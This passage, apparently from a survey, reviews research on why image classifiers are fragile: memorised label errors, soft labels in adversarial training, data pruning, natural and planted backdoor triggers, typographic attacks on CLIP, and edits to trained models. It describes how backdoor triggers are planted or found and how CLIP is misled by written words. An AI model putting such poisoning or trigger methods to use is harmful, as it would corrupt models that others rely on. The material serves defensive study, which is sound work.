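Wrong labels cause the fragility in Nakkiran's experiment with black and white squares, which showed that a network can be fragile even when the data contains no fragile patterns. Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 image, and its values are all −1 (black) or all +1 (white). Nakkiran added random noise between −0.1 and 0.1 to every value and gave 10% of the images the wrong label. A linear classifier that adds up the values and checks the sign of the total withstands changes of up to 0.9 to each value, because the noise leaves every value at least 0.9 from zero.

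Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images for 20 epochs, until it gave 99.9% of them their assigned labels, so it must have fitted nearly all of the roughly 1,000 wrong labels. A change of 0.01 per value was then enough to reverse its answer on almost every test image. When he stopped training after one epoch, the network was robust.

In the first epoch the network learns to classify by colour, which matches 90% of the labels. To fit the rest, it must classify some black images as white, and only pixel noise distinguishes those from other black images. Any two black images differ by at most 0.2 in each pixel value, so an attacker who can change each value by up to 0.2 can turn any black test image into a mislabelled black training image. Once a network of any design has fitted one mislabelled image of each colour, it has no robustness to changes of that size.

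Nakkiran's network failed at a twentieth of that budget, and a rough calculation suggests why. Suppose a network recognises one mislabelled image by adding up an image's 3,072 noise values, each multiplied by the sign of the corresponding value in the mislabelled image. The total is about 154 for the mislabelled image and close to zero for any other, with a standard deviation of 3.2. If the network's answer changes at half the mislabelled image's total, 77, an attacker can change it by moving every value by 0.025. Each change is well within the ordinary noise, but the changes add up to a total that such noise would never reach by chance.

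### What the theory guarantees

In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) turned the first part of this argument into a theorem about adversarial error, the share of test inputs for which some change within the budget produces a wrong answer. "Benign overfitting" means that a network memorises wrong labels and still classifies clean test images well.

They assume that the data form clumps. There are k balls of radius ρ that together contain at least a share $c_1$ of the data. Each ball contains at least $c_2/k$ of the data, all from one class. Every training label is wrong with probability η, independently of the others. If the number of training examples m satisfies

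$$m \ge \frac{k}{\eta\, c_2}\ln\frac{k}{\delta},$$

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all the training labels has an adversarial error of at least $c_1$ at a budget of 2ρ. With that many examples, every ball is likely to contain a wrong label, and no two points in a ball are more than 2ρ apart.

The squares meet these assumptions exactly, with two balls of radius 0.1 that contain all the data. For η = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula shows that 74 training images are enough to guarantee 100% adversarial error at a budget of 0.2.

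Photographs may not form clumps of this kind. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, removed both assumptions about the balls. They take any closed and bounded region that contains a share μ of the data, and let N be the number of balls of radius ρ/2 needed to cover it. For two classes, if

$$m \ge \frac{8N}{\mu\,\eta}\ln\frac{2N}{\delta},$$

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all the labels has an adversarial error of at least μ/4 at a budget of ρ.

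The theorem holds for any data, but N usually grows exponentially with the number of pixels. For MNIST at a budget of 0.2, Paleka and Sanyal estimate that it would need at least $10^{784}$ training images. They also proved that the guarantee can't be much improved without further assumptions. For data spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, some classifier fits $1.01^d$ examples, wrong labels included, yet its adversarial error shrinks to zero as d grows. Random points in many dimensions are far apart, so this classifier can be wrong at the mislabelled points and right everywhere else.

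### How many test images does a wrong label affect?

The effect of wrong labels depends on how often the mislabelled training images fall near test images. A test image's neighbourhood is the set of images that an attacker can turn it into. Suppose that any given training image has a probability of 0.001 of falling in that neighbourhood. If a network has memorised 500 wrong labels, the chance that none of the mislabelled images falls in the neighbourhood is $0.999^{500}$, or 61%, so 39% of test images are at risk. With 50 wrong labels, only 5% are. Correcting nine in ten of the errors would then protect about a third of all test images.

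Neighbourhoods in real image data may be far emptier. A training image falls in an ℓ∞ neighbourhood only if all its values are within the budget. If an image had just 100 independent values, each with a 90% chance of being close enough, the probability would be $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.00003. The 500 wrong labels would then put 1.3% of test images at risk. The 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image are not independent, but two unrelated photographs agree to within 8/255 on far fewer than 90% of them.

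Experiments have found that memorised labels matter much more than neighbourhoods alone would explain. For photographs, neighbourhoods alone would give them almost no effect. Sanyal and colleagues gave a share of the MNIST training images random labels, and adversarial error rose sharply with that share while clean error rose slowly. They also built a simpler problem from noisy copies of one "0" and one "1". With the noisiest copies, clean error stayed near zero over a range of label noise in which adversarial error jumped. Most adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training images in the network's representation, as expected if memorised labels caused the errors.

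Paleka and Sanyal used earlier CIFAR-10 results to show that the neighbourhood account fits badly. Adversarial error reached 80% with 70% label noise at a budget of 0.001, and also with 10% label noise at a budget of 0.004. If the account were right, a seventh of the wrong labels could have the same effect at four times the budget only if each neighbourhood then contained about seven times as much data. Neighbourhoods grow at that rate in data with fewer than two dimensions ($4^{1.4} \approx 7$), but photographs vary in many more ways.

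A memorised label must therefore change a network's predictions well beyond its own neighbourhood. Paleka and Sanyal illustrated this by flipping 10% of the labels on 50 points that lay almost in a plane in three dimensions. A small network that fitted these labels made wrong predictions within the plane only in patches around the mislabelled points. But at a distance of 0.04 above or below the plane, it gave nearly everything the same label. An attacker could change the network's prediction almost anywhere by moving off the plane, where there were no training data. The probability in the neighbourhood calculation should count every test image affected this way, so it depends on the network as well as the data.

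### How common are wrong labels?

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured error rates in ten widely used data sets. A program flagged examples whose labels disagreed with the predictions of a model that had not trained on them. Five people then looked at each flagged example, or at a random sample in the two largest sets. A label counted as an error if fewer than three of them accepted it.

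| Image data set | Wrong labels |
|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.54% |
| Caltech-256 (photographs of objects) | 1.54% |
| ImageNet | 5.83% |
| CIFAR-100 (CIFAR-10's counterpart with 100 classes) | 5.85% |
| QuickDraw (quick sketches) | 10.12% |

These are lower bounds, because nobody checked the examples that the program did not flag. Most of the figures are for test sets, but a network memorises training labels. If the rate is the same in CIFAR-10's training set, about 270 of its 50,000 labels are wrong. Many such errors have no obvious correction. A majority of reviewers agreed with the program's suggested replacement for only 18 of the 54 wrong labels in the CIFAR-10 test set.

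No published experiment appears to have corrected the labels of a standard image data set and compared robust accuracy before and after. The closest is an experiment by Paleka and Sanyal, which used less accurate labels instead. They used versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which each label was the majority vote of three new annotators. About 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels and 40% of the CIFAR-100 labels were wrong. They trained a ResNet-34 on each version until it fitted every label, and compared it with networks trained on the original labels and on labels with the same number of random errors.

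Random label errors raised adversarial error under PGD more than human ones did on both data sets. On CIFAR-10, the network that memorised the human errors was almost as robust as the one trained on the original labels. Correcting the 9% of labels that were wrong would therefore have improved robustness very little, and the original labels probably contain far fewer errors.

Paleka and Sanyal attribute the difference to where the errors fall. The images that people mislabelled were harder than average for a network to classify when it hadn't been trained on them, so they were probably unusual. An unusual image has few others near it, so a wrong label there puts few test images at risk. Random errors also fall on typical images, which have many neighbours. In theory, random errors do nearly as much harm as those of an attacker who chooses which examples to mislabel, provided there are twice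 as many of them and the training set is somewhat larger.

### Softer labels in adversarial training

Adversarial training can create label noise even when every original label is right. Each attacked image keeps the label of the image it came from, and Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, argue that this label is often too certain. Suppose an attack makes pictures of dogs ambiguous, so that the right label is 90% "dog" and 10% other classes. Labelling them all "dog" then has the same effect as getting about 10% of the labels wrong. Dong and colleagues derived a lower bound on this noise. The bound increases with the perturbation budget (as long as the budget is small) and with the ambiguity of the original images.

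They use it to explain robust overfitting. During adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images typically peaks and then declines, while on training images it keeps rising. To test this explanation, they took 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, attacked them once at up to 16/255, and trained a network on the results in the standard way. Test error began to rise partway through training, as it does when labels are wrong. Test error did not rise this way when they instead added random noise of up to 80/255 to the images.

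Their remedy is to train one network adversarially and use its predictions to soften the labels for a second. If y is the original label and f(x′; T) the first network's class probabilities for the attacked image, the new label is

$$\tilde y = \lambda f(x';T) + (1-\lambda)\,y.$$

A higher temperature T spreads the probabilities more evenly over the classes. Dong and colleagues chose T and λ to make the softened labels as accurate as possible on attacked validation images. They then measured a ResNet-18's robust accuracy, both at its peak and at the end of training, under AutoAttack at ℓ∞ 8/255.

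| Data set | Original labels: peak → end | Softened labels: peak → end |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.35% → 41.42% | 49.05% → 48.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.79% → 19.75% | 26.36% → 26.24% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 17.20% → 15.40% | 18.29% → 18.39% |

Softened labels almost eliminated the decline, but stopping training at the peak would also avoid most of it. Compared with the peak, softened labels added 1.1 to 1.7 points. Clean accuracy at the peak rose by about 1.5 points on the two CIFAR sets and fell slightly on Tiny-ImageNet.

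Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, explain the same benefit through features that several classes share. Wheels help a network tell a truck from a frog, but they also raise its score for "automobile", which a label of 100% "truck" penalises. Wei and colleagues suggest that the network therefore stops using such features late in training, although they make it more robust.

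To measure this, they multiplied each activation in a network's representation by its weight for the correct class, averaged the results over the attacked test images of that class, and added up the similarities between these class averages. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, this score was 16.7 after ten epochs, 25.6 when robust accuracy peaked at 47.8%, and 9.0 at the end of training, when robust accuracy had fallen to 42.5%. With softened labels, the score did not drop much. They also proved that, in a simple linear model, training stops using shared features above a certain perturbation budget, and that softer labels raise this limit.

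The score and robust accuracy fall together after the peak, but this doesn't show that one causes the other. After ten epochs the score was well above its final value, yet robust accuracy was only 36.9%, so shared features alone don't make a network robust. The two explanations are compatible, since in both a fully certain label is a poor target for an attacked image. Neither depends on annotator mistakes, so checking the data set for errors would not produce this gain.

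*Soften to Defend* (2024) found that as adversarial training continues, a network's confidence on attacked images matches its accuracy less and less. Softened labels taken from a network late in training could therefore make the network trained on them overconfident too.

### Dropping examples

Adversarial training already fails to learn some wrong labels. Sanyal and colleagues gave 15% of the MNIST training images random labels and trained one network in the standard way and another adversarially. The standard network fitted all the labels, while the adversarially trained one misclassified 997 training images, 994 of which had random labels. But 15% of MNIST is several thousand images, so the adversarially trained network must still have fitted most of the wrong labels.

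On CIFAR-10, adversarially trained networks also misclassify rare images that are correctly labeled, such as an unusual kind of cat. Sanyal and colleagues found pairs of nearly identical training and test images that such a network misclassified but a standard network classified correctly. Ignoring the rare training image reduces accuracy on the similar test image. Dropping examples because they are hard for a robust network to classify may reduce clean accuracy in the same way.

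Dong, Liu and Shang tested this kind of selection in *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training* (2021). They scored each training image by the share of epochs in which a network classified its attacked version correctly:

1. Train several networks adversarially on the whole data set and rank the images by their average score.
2. Drop a fraction of the images, starting with the lowest scores.
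3. Train a new network adversarially on the rest, and measure its robust accuracy under AutoAttack at ℓ∞ 8/255.
4. Repeat with the same number of randomly chosen images dropped, to separate the effect of the selection from that of a smaller data set.

Dropping random images quickly reduced robust accuracy, but dropping the lowest-scoring 40% of CIFAR-10, 60% of CIFAR-100 or 50% of Tiny-ImageNet reduced it by less than 1%. Dropping only the lowest-scoring few sometimes raised accuracy slightly above that of the full set. Robust overfitting disappeared on CIFAR-10 once about 30% of the images were gone. The gap between accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack also shrank, so the low-scoring images had made the networks look more robust than they were.

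These images can't all be label errors, since they make up 40% of CIFAR-10 and only about 0.5% of its labels are wrong. Dong and colleagues inspected the worst ones and described many as ambiguous. The difficult images are also useful in standard training, where the difficult half of CIFAR-10 gave higher clean accuracy than the easy half.

The survey *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes an experiment that seems to contradict this. Researchers took the 13% of training images that an adversarially trained network misclassified, and trained a new network without attacking those images. Robust accuracy fell drastically. Doing the same with an equal number of correctly classified images made little difference. But the misclassified images were still in the training set, so the new network could fit them with fragile patterns without being penalized.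 Dropping the images prevents this, which may be why it does less harm.

Influence functions could allow a more precise selection. They estimate how removing a single training example z would change the loss on test images, without retraining. If there are n training examples and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, the change is approximately

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z).$$

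*Soft Weighted Machine Unlearning* (2025) applies this idea to attacked test images and a linear model. A negative value predicts that removing the example will lower the loss under attack. The attack moves each test image straight across the decision boundary, however far away that is. Because the attack has no fixed budget, the result does not translate into robust accuracy.

The estimate is also only an approximation around the current parameters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that it can fail when retraining would change the parameters a lot, which removing thousands of examples at once could easily do. The paper also warns that influence functions do not certify robustness. An attacker would design new perturbations for the retrained model.

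*Less is More* (2018), an early attempt to remove outliers, reports that a method based on a culled training set of 39,330 images detected adversarial examples on SVHN with about 94% accuracy. This figure cannot be compared with robust accuracy, because detecting an attacked image is a different task from classifying it correctly.

### When every label is right

Correcting the labels of the squares would remove the network's fragility entirely, because the wrong labels were its only cause. Photographs are different because their fragile patterns help to classify new images, as the relabelled data sets of Ilyas and colleagues showed. Memorised mistakes could not do that. The classifier in the two-feature example is also completely fragile, even if all its labels are right.

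Sanyal and colleagues reach the same conclusion, that removing wrong labels is not enough to make a network robust. They suspect that standard training also leads networks to draw overly simple boundaries between classes. More detailed labels might counteract this, since a network must learn more about the subgroups within a class to separate them. They trained a ResNet-50 on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and then combined its scores into the data set's 20 broader categories. At every perturbation budget they tested, this network had lower adversarial error than one trained directly on the broad categories, even though the broad labels were just as correct.

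For standard training on CIFAR-10, correcting the remaining label errors would probably change robust accuracy very little. ImageNet, CIFAR-100 and QuickDraw have at least ten times as many errors, so correcting them could help more, but nobody seems to have measured this. Even with perfect labels, a network could still use a fragile texture that really does distinguish cats from dogs.

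## Can visible patterns such as objects and text be found and removed?

Visible patterns are easier to remove than imperceptible ones if someone thinks to look for them. The best-studied case is written text, which misleads some models when it appears in an image. A program can find text in billions of training images. Researchers have also switched off the parts of trained models that read text. This raised accuracy on images with misleading words by up to 22 points and lowered it on ordinary images by less than one point. Other visible patterns go unnoticed because they are rare, and some can't be removed because they define a class.

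### Natural triggers

In a backdoor attack, an attacker adds a fixed pattern, called the trigger, to a small share of the training images and labels those images with a chosen class. The trigger can be as obvious as a red square. A network trained on the data works normally on images without the trigger, but predicts the chosen class when the attacker adds the trigger to a new image.

A natural trigger is a visible pattern in unmanipulated data that pushes models towards one class wherever someone adds it. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a tennis ball, which has its own class in ImageNet. Adding a ball to a photograph of something else can make an ImageNet classifier label the photograph "tennis ball". Earlier researchers found that adding antlers to CIFAR-10 images of other classes makes networks more likely to classify them as "deer".

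Like a non-robust feature, a natural trigger predicts the label in the training data, and an attacker can easily exploit it. But pasting a ball into an image changes pixel values by far more than 8/255, so adversarial training limited to changes of that size does not prepare a network for it.

### Can a program tell a planted trigger from an ordinary feature?

Defences against backdoor attacks usually treat the altered images as outliers and try to remove them. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that this cannot work in general, because a planted trigger may look exactly like an ordinary feature. They demonstrated this by pasting computer-generated hats onto some of ImageNet's cat photographs. The labels were still correct, and the images looked fairly realistic. Networks trained on this data were more likely to predict "cat" when an image had a hat added to it.

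Two data sets of cat photographs could be identical even though an attacker pasted the hats into one and cat owners dressed up their pets in the other. A program that has only the images and labels must give the same answer for both, so it will be wrong about one of them. To do better, it would need information about how often cats wear hats in clean photographs. Classical methods for removing outliers rely on this kind of information, for example that the clean data roughly follow a bell curve, but nobody has a comparable description of photographs.

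Every defence therefore depends on some assumption, and Khaddaj and colleagues explain how the common ones fail. Some defences assume that altered images form a separate cluster in the network's representation, but an attacker who knows this can design images that don't. Others assume that the trigger is small, but it can be as large as a hat. Others assume that altered images don't help the network to classify clean ones, but they can help if their labels are correct.

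### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, which concerns the trigger's effect. They treat a feature φ as a yes-or-no property of an image, such as whether it contains a hat. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the network's average output on images with the feature when exactly k of its training images have it. The output here measures how clearly the network favours the assigned label. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more such training image:

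$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k).$$

They assume that the trigger is stronger than any other feature that appears in the same number of training images. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defence should look for that one first.

To estimate strength, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 networks for each experiment, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, and then fitted a linear model that predicts the output on any image from the list of training images used. The linear model's weights show how much each training image helps with each other image. Images that share a trigger help one another, so the altered images should form the group with the largest weights among themselves. Khaddaj and colleagues proved that they do, provided the assumption holds by a large enough margin and the linear model is accurate enough. Finding this group exactly takes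 too much computation, so they used an approximate search and usually removed the 10% of images that it scored highest.

The method was tested on eight attacks, which altered between 1.5% and 10% of the training images. Without a defence, accuracy on images with the trigger ranged from 10.67% to 75.58%. After removal and retraining, it was at least 83.13% for every attack, while accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points. An older method, which assumes that training on altered images doesn't help a model classify clean ones, did slightly better on six of the attacks and always lowered accuracy on clean images by less than one point. But on one of the other two attacks, accuracy on images with the trigger was 71.27% with the older method, compared with 84.66% with the new one.

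Attackers had planted all of these triggers, and the method may not work as well on patterns that occur naturally. In one experiment the assumption failed at first because too many training images had the trigger. Even a random half of the data contained so many of them that adding another made almost no difference, and the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Khaddaj and colleagues solved this by training on 30% of the data instead. Nearly every training image in the "tennis ball" class contains a ball, so the ball's measured strength could be close to zero for the same reason. If the search did find those images, removing them would delete nearly the whole class.

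### Searching trained models for triggers

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched models instead of data. (This is not the group that studied stability attacks.) They looked for a fixed change that makes a model assign most images to one target class, although a person would still recognise what each image shows. The simplest such change is a pasted patch. If the mask m equals 1 where the patch covers the image x and 0 elsewhere, and δ is the pattern on the patch, the altered image is

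$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot\delta.$$

The search adjusts m and δ on a few hundred images to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[L(f(x'), y_t) + \lambda\left(\frac{\|m\|_0}{\beta}\right)^{b}\right].$$

The first term is the loss for the target class $y_t$. The second grows steeply as the number of covered pixels, $\|m\|_0$, approaches the limit β, which keeps the patch small. With other formulas for x′, the same search can find faint overlays or changes in the style of the whole image.

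Tao, Wang and colleagues applied such searches to 56 downloaded, normally trained models, most of them image classifiers. They found 315 natural triggers, with at least one in every model, while existing scanners for planted triggers found at most 65. In one ImageNet network, a patch covering 0.9% of the image produced the target class on 93.82% of the validation images. Adding the word "tomatoes" changed the output of one text classifier on 90% of film reviews.

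Some of the 315 changes are hardly surprising. One type replaces half of the image, which might make a person hesitate too. It succeeded 99.95% of the time on average across 20 CIFAR-10 networks.

To find out where the triggers come from, Tao, Wang and colleagues optimised some on three CIFAR-10 networks together and tested them on networks of other designs. Most succeeded more than 70% of the time. They conclude that the data set is the main cause, and suspect that the networks learn similar low-level patterns from it. Transfer between networks supports this conclusion, but it doesn't show that changing the data would remove the triggers. The search also produces a patch of coloured pixels, which doesn't indicate what to look for in the training photographs.

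Natural triggers were also hard to remove from trained models. Pruning neurons that are rarely active, a standard remedy for planted triggers, hardly affected them, because the network also uses the features involved for ordinary images. Retraining worked better. Tao, Wang and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 network on images with newly generated patches, much as in adversarial training, which reduced the success rate of patches from 94.99% to 26.93% and clean accuracy from 93.07% to 91.04%. The retraining protected less well against other kinds of trigger. One attack that changes the style of the whole image still worked 73.28% of the time, down from 89.87%.

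### Searching the data for triggers

*Statistical Adversaries* (Mandal, Reddy and Malatynski, 2026) looked for triggers in the data without optimising an attack on any model. It searched ImageNet for patterns strongly linked to particular labels, then used statistical controls to discard links that could be due to chance. These controls are essential in a data set with 1,000 classes, because testing 1,000 candidate patterns against every class takes a million comparisons. If each comparison had a 1% probability of producing a false link, about 10,000 false links would pass.

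Mandal and colleagues report that the remaining patterns changed models' predictions predictably and were more targeted than general damage to the image. The effect also transferred between architectures. This is stronger evidence that the data are the cause than the transfer of optimised patches is, because a pattern calculated from the data alone is unlikely to depend on a quirk of one network. However, a pattern can shift a prediction towards a class without making that class the network's top prediction. The patterns are also directions in the space of images, like those Goh calculated for trucks and frogs, so a person can't look for them in a photograph.

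Other researchers have searched public image collections for ordinary objects that an attacker could use as triggers. Their program finds groups of images that contain a suitable object, along with the classes it could be used against. The attacker then only has to relabel those images. Networks trained on the relabelled images behave like networks trained on images collected by hand for the purpose. The objects occur naturally in the images, but the relabelling creates their link to the class.

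### Written words in images

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for text. OpenAI trained them on 400 million images with captions, so that an image and its caption get similar lists. To classify an image, a user writes a short description of each class, and CLIP picks the description most similar to the image.

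This makes CLIP easy to mislead. If someone writes "banana" on a picture of a firearm, the picture may match the description of a banana better than that of a firearm. Researchers call this a typographic attack. An attacker can carry it out with pen and paper, without access to the model.

### Filtering text out of the training data

Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, traced the weakness to captions that repeat words printed in the image. They ran a text-recognition program on the 1.99 billion images of LAION-2B, the public collection used to train OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. The program found text in 54.6% of the images, and in 33.4% the caption repeated at least one of the printed words. A network can match such an image to its caption by reading the words, without recognising anything else in the image.

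One test of how much CLIP relies on reading painted over the text in images and recalculated the similarity between each image and its caption. The average similarity fell from 0.336 to 0.297. Painting over areas like those text covers in other images lowered it only to 0.326, so most of the drop came from losing the words.

LAION's creators used CLIP to clean their data, discarding every image-caption pair with a similarity below 0.28. Text printed in an image raises the similarity when the caption repeats it, so the filter favoured such pairs. Lin and colleagues found that OpenCLIP, trained on the filtered collection, was even more biased towards text than the original CLIP, apparently because filtering with CLIP had passed on its bias.

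They then trained CLIP models on subsets of the data with different amounts of text. Models trained on image-caption pairs whose captions repeat words printed in the image became good at spotting text but lost most of their zero-shot ability on other tasks. Leaving out such pairs should therefore weaken CLIP's tendency to read text in images without much harming what it learns from each remaining pair.

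The main drawback is the amount of data lost. Removing every image in which the program found text would discard 1.08 billion images and leave about 900 million. Removing only those that share a word with their caption would discard 664 million. Even then, some printed captions would remain, because the program performs poorly on images with more than 100 words, about 2% of the collection, and misspells words in others. When Lin and colleagues allowed for near matches, the share of caption words that also appeared in the image rose from 15.42% to 30.46%.

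### Switching off the parts of a model that read

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) edited trained OpenCLIP models rather than their training data. These models divide an image into patches and process them in a series of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which give every patch a weight and add information from the heavily weighted patches to a running summary of the image. The model computes its output from this summary.

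Hufe and colleagues trained a simple classifier at each layer to identify the printed word from the summary. Accuracy was low in the early layers, rose sharply in the second half of the model and exceeded 99% at the last layer, while information about the object built up gradually. This suggested that a few attention heads in the later layers add most of the information about the word to the summary.

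To find these heads, they pasted text near the bottom of 10,000 photographs that originally contained little of it. Because they knew which patches contained the text, they could calculate how much of each head's attention went to it. If $A_t(x)$ is the weight that a head gives to patch t of image x, its score is

$$T = \sum_x \frac{\sum_{t \in \text{text}} A_t(x)}{\sum_t A_t(x)}.$$

A few heads scored far above the rest, all of them in the second half of the model. Hufe and colleagues then proceeded as follows:

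1. Rank all the heads by score.
2. Switch off the highest-ranked head by setting its contribution to the summary to zero.
3. Leave it off if this raises accuracy on images with misleading words, and otherwise switch it back on.
4. Continue down the list, and stop before accuracy on ordinary images falls by a full point, or after ten heads in a row have brought no improvement.

The procedure switched off at most 10.1% of a model's heads. Accuracy rose by up to 22.06 points on a version of ImageNet-100 (100 of the ImageNet classes) with a wrong class name pasted onto each image, and fell by less than one point on the ordinary version. On other sets of images with misleading words, some of them real photographs, accuracy rose by up to 31 points. On nearly all the standard test sets, it fell by at most about one point. The only larger losses were 1.74 points on aircraft and 1.17 on food, both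 in the same model.

In a separate test, Hufe and colleagues varied the selected heads' attention to the patches. Reducing this attention weakened the attacks and increasing it strengthened them, so these heads do carry the printed word into the summary. In one example, a firearm labelled "banana", reducing the attention raised the probability of "firearm" from 3.2% to 75.4%.

The edited models are also worse at reading text, which accuracy on objects does not measure. Hufe and colleagues recommend these models where the risk of manipulation outweighs the benefit of recognising text, which would rule out a tool for searching street signs or packaging. The words in their test images were also fixed beforehand. An attacker who knew which heads were turned off could look for lettering that the remaining heads still detect, and might succeed more often than the attacks in these tests.

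Filtering requires training a new model on hundreds of millions of images, but anyone can reuse the filtered data. Switching off heads requires no training and works on models with billions of parameters, but it has to be repeated for each model. Finding the heads also requires images where the position of the text is known, though *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) proposes a way to find them without such labels. Switching off heads depends on the model processing text in only a few of them, and it may not process other patterns that way.

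### Why text is easier to remove than an invisible pattern

Text is easier to remove because a person can name it. Existing programs can then locate it in any image, and researchers can make pairs of images that differ only in the printed word. Covering the word on a picture of a firearm leaves the firearm intact. Anyone can check whether the removal worked by writing a new word on an image and seeing if the model's answer changes.

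Researchers depend on a trained network for each of these steps when the pattern is imperceptible. Fragile features remained in the robustified images, but nobody could have told by looking at them. If a robust and a fragile feature occupy the same pixels, covering one also covers the other.

### Rare patterns and patterns that define a class

Being able to name a pattern helps only if somebody already suspects it is there. Few people would think to check whether the cats in a data set wear hats, and a search that returns coloured patches or directions wouldn't give them a reason to. Removing every rare pattern as a precaution would also remove useful ones. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that many features that help a network classify new images occur in only a few training images.

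A pattern that defines its class can't usefully be removed. Covering every tennis ball would leave the "tennis ball" class without any visible tennis balls. The association between the ball and the label is also correct. When someone adds a ball to a photograph of a dog, the image contains both, but ImageNet allows only one label. The error is that the network gives a small ball more weight than a large dog.

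More varied data could weaken this link without deleting anything. Suppose 1,000 training photographs labelled "tennis ball" contain a ball, and so do 50 labelled "dog". Then 95% of the images with a ball are labelled "tennis ball". Adding 950 photographs of dogs with balls, labelled "dog", lowers this to 50%, so the network has to use the rest of the image to decide. But someone would first have to notice the problem with the ball and then find the 950 photographs, and do the same for antlers and every other natural trigger.

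## Can the features be removed from a model that is already trained?

Editing a trained image classifier has so far made it only slightly more robust. The best-documented edit raised the robust accuracy of a standard CIFAR-10 network from about 1% to 4% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and added one or two percentage points to adversarially trained networks. Some related defences were reported to gain much more, but most of their gains disappeared under stronger attacks. One possible reason editing helps so little is that networks store many features in the same dimensions, so no part of the network contains only fragile ones. Further training on attacked images looks more promising, and changes the network's features as well as how it uses them.

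### Keeping only the most robust directions

Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Feature Inference*, proposed an edit that changes only the last layer. A network computes its score for class c by multiplying the representation φ(x) of an image by that class's weights, $\beta_c$. The method looks for directions in the representation that it expects to be robust and removes everything else from the weights:

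1. Run all n training images through the network and record their representations.
2. Compute the matrix $\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_x \phi(x)\phi(x)^\top$. Its eigenvectors $u_i$ are uncorrelated directions in the representation, and each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ measures how large the representations are along that direction.
3. For each class, score every direction by

$$s_c(u_i) = \lambda_i\,(\beta_c^\top u_i)^2.$$

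4. Keep the K directions with the highest scores for each class, and collect them in a matrix $\tilde U$. In the main experiments, K is the number of classes.
5. Replace the last layer's weights β with $\tilde U \tilde U^\top \beta$, which deletes any part of them that lies along a discarded direction.

The edited network is the same size and speed as before. A direction scores highly if images vary a lot along it and the class's weights use it.

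Singh and colleagues derive the score from a lower limit on robust usefulness. This limit is a direction's usefulness minus the most that an attacker could reduce it by. But they calculate this reduction from the fastest rate at which the whole representation can change, so it is the same whichever directions they keep. The score therefore ranks directions by usefulness alone. Singh and colleagues prove this and count it as an advantage, because keeping the most useful directions lowers clean accuracy only slightly. However, the method can also keep a direction that is both very useful and very fragile.

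Both outcomes are possible in the two-feature example if the representation is ($x_1$, $x_2$). For the fragile classifier, the two directions score 0.64 and 0.36. Keeping only the first direction leaves the same robust function that the neural tangent kernel recovered, which has 90% robust accuracy. Setting the weight on $x_2$ to zero left the classifier guessing, but here the matrix Σ contains the correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the training data, which brings $x_1$ into the classifier.

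Now suppose $x_1$ matches the label only 80% of the time. The scores become 0.36 and 0.64, so the method keeps the other direction. The classifier is still right on all clean data and wrong on all attacked data, although a classifier that used only $x_1$ would have 80% robust accuracy.

### Gains on standard and adversarially trained networks

Singh and colleagues tested the edit on ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10, using 40 steps of PGD for the ℓ∞ attack and 100 for the ℓ2 attack. They attacked the edited network directly, so the attack took the edit into account.

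| Training before the edit | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.28% → 88.53% | 1.02% → 4.35% | 0.39% → 9.73% |
| Standard, on the robustified set | 78.69% → 78.75% | 1.30% → 7.01% | 9.63% → 11.00% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 83.53% → 83.22% | 42.20% → 43.29% | 54.61% → 55.03% |
| Adversarial, with the Carlini–Wagner loss | 85.16% → 84.91% | 40.12% → 42.33% | 55.18% → 56.68% |
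| TRADES | 81.22% → 80.68% | 51.93% → 53.50% | 59.87% → 61.27% |

The standard network lost almost seven points of clean accuracy and still misclassified over 95% of images attacked at 8/255. Adversarial training with the same architecture gave about ten times as much robust accuracy. The adversarially trained networks lost less than one point of clean accuracy but gained little.

Even these small gains are uncertain. When Singh and colleagues made adversarial examples for the edited version of the Carlini–Wagner network and tried them on the unedited version, its accuracy fell to 3.92%. PGD aimed directly at the unedited network had left about 40%. A transferred attack that beats a direct one is a warning sign of obfuscated gradients, and here it means that the direct attack was much too weak. The gap was smaller for the PGD-trained network, whose accuracy was 34.80% on examples made for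 its edited version and 42.20% on examples made for the unedited network itself. Singh and colleagues take these results as a sign that the edited networks are stronger. The results also mean that the accuracies measured before the edit were too high, and the same attack may also have been too weak after the edit.

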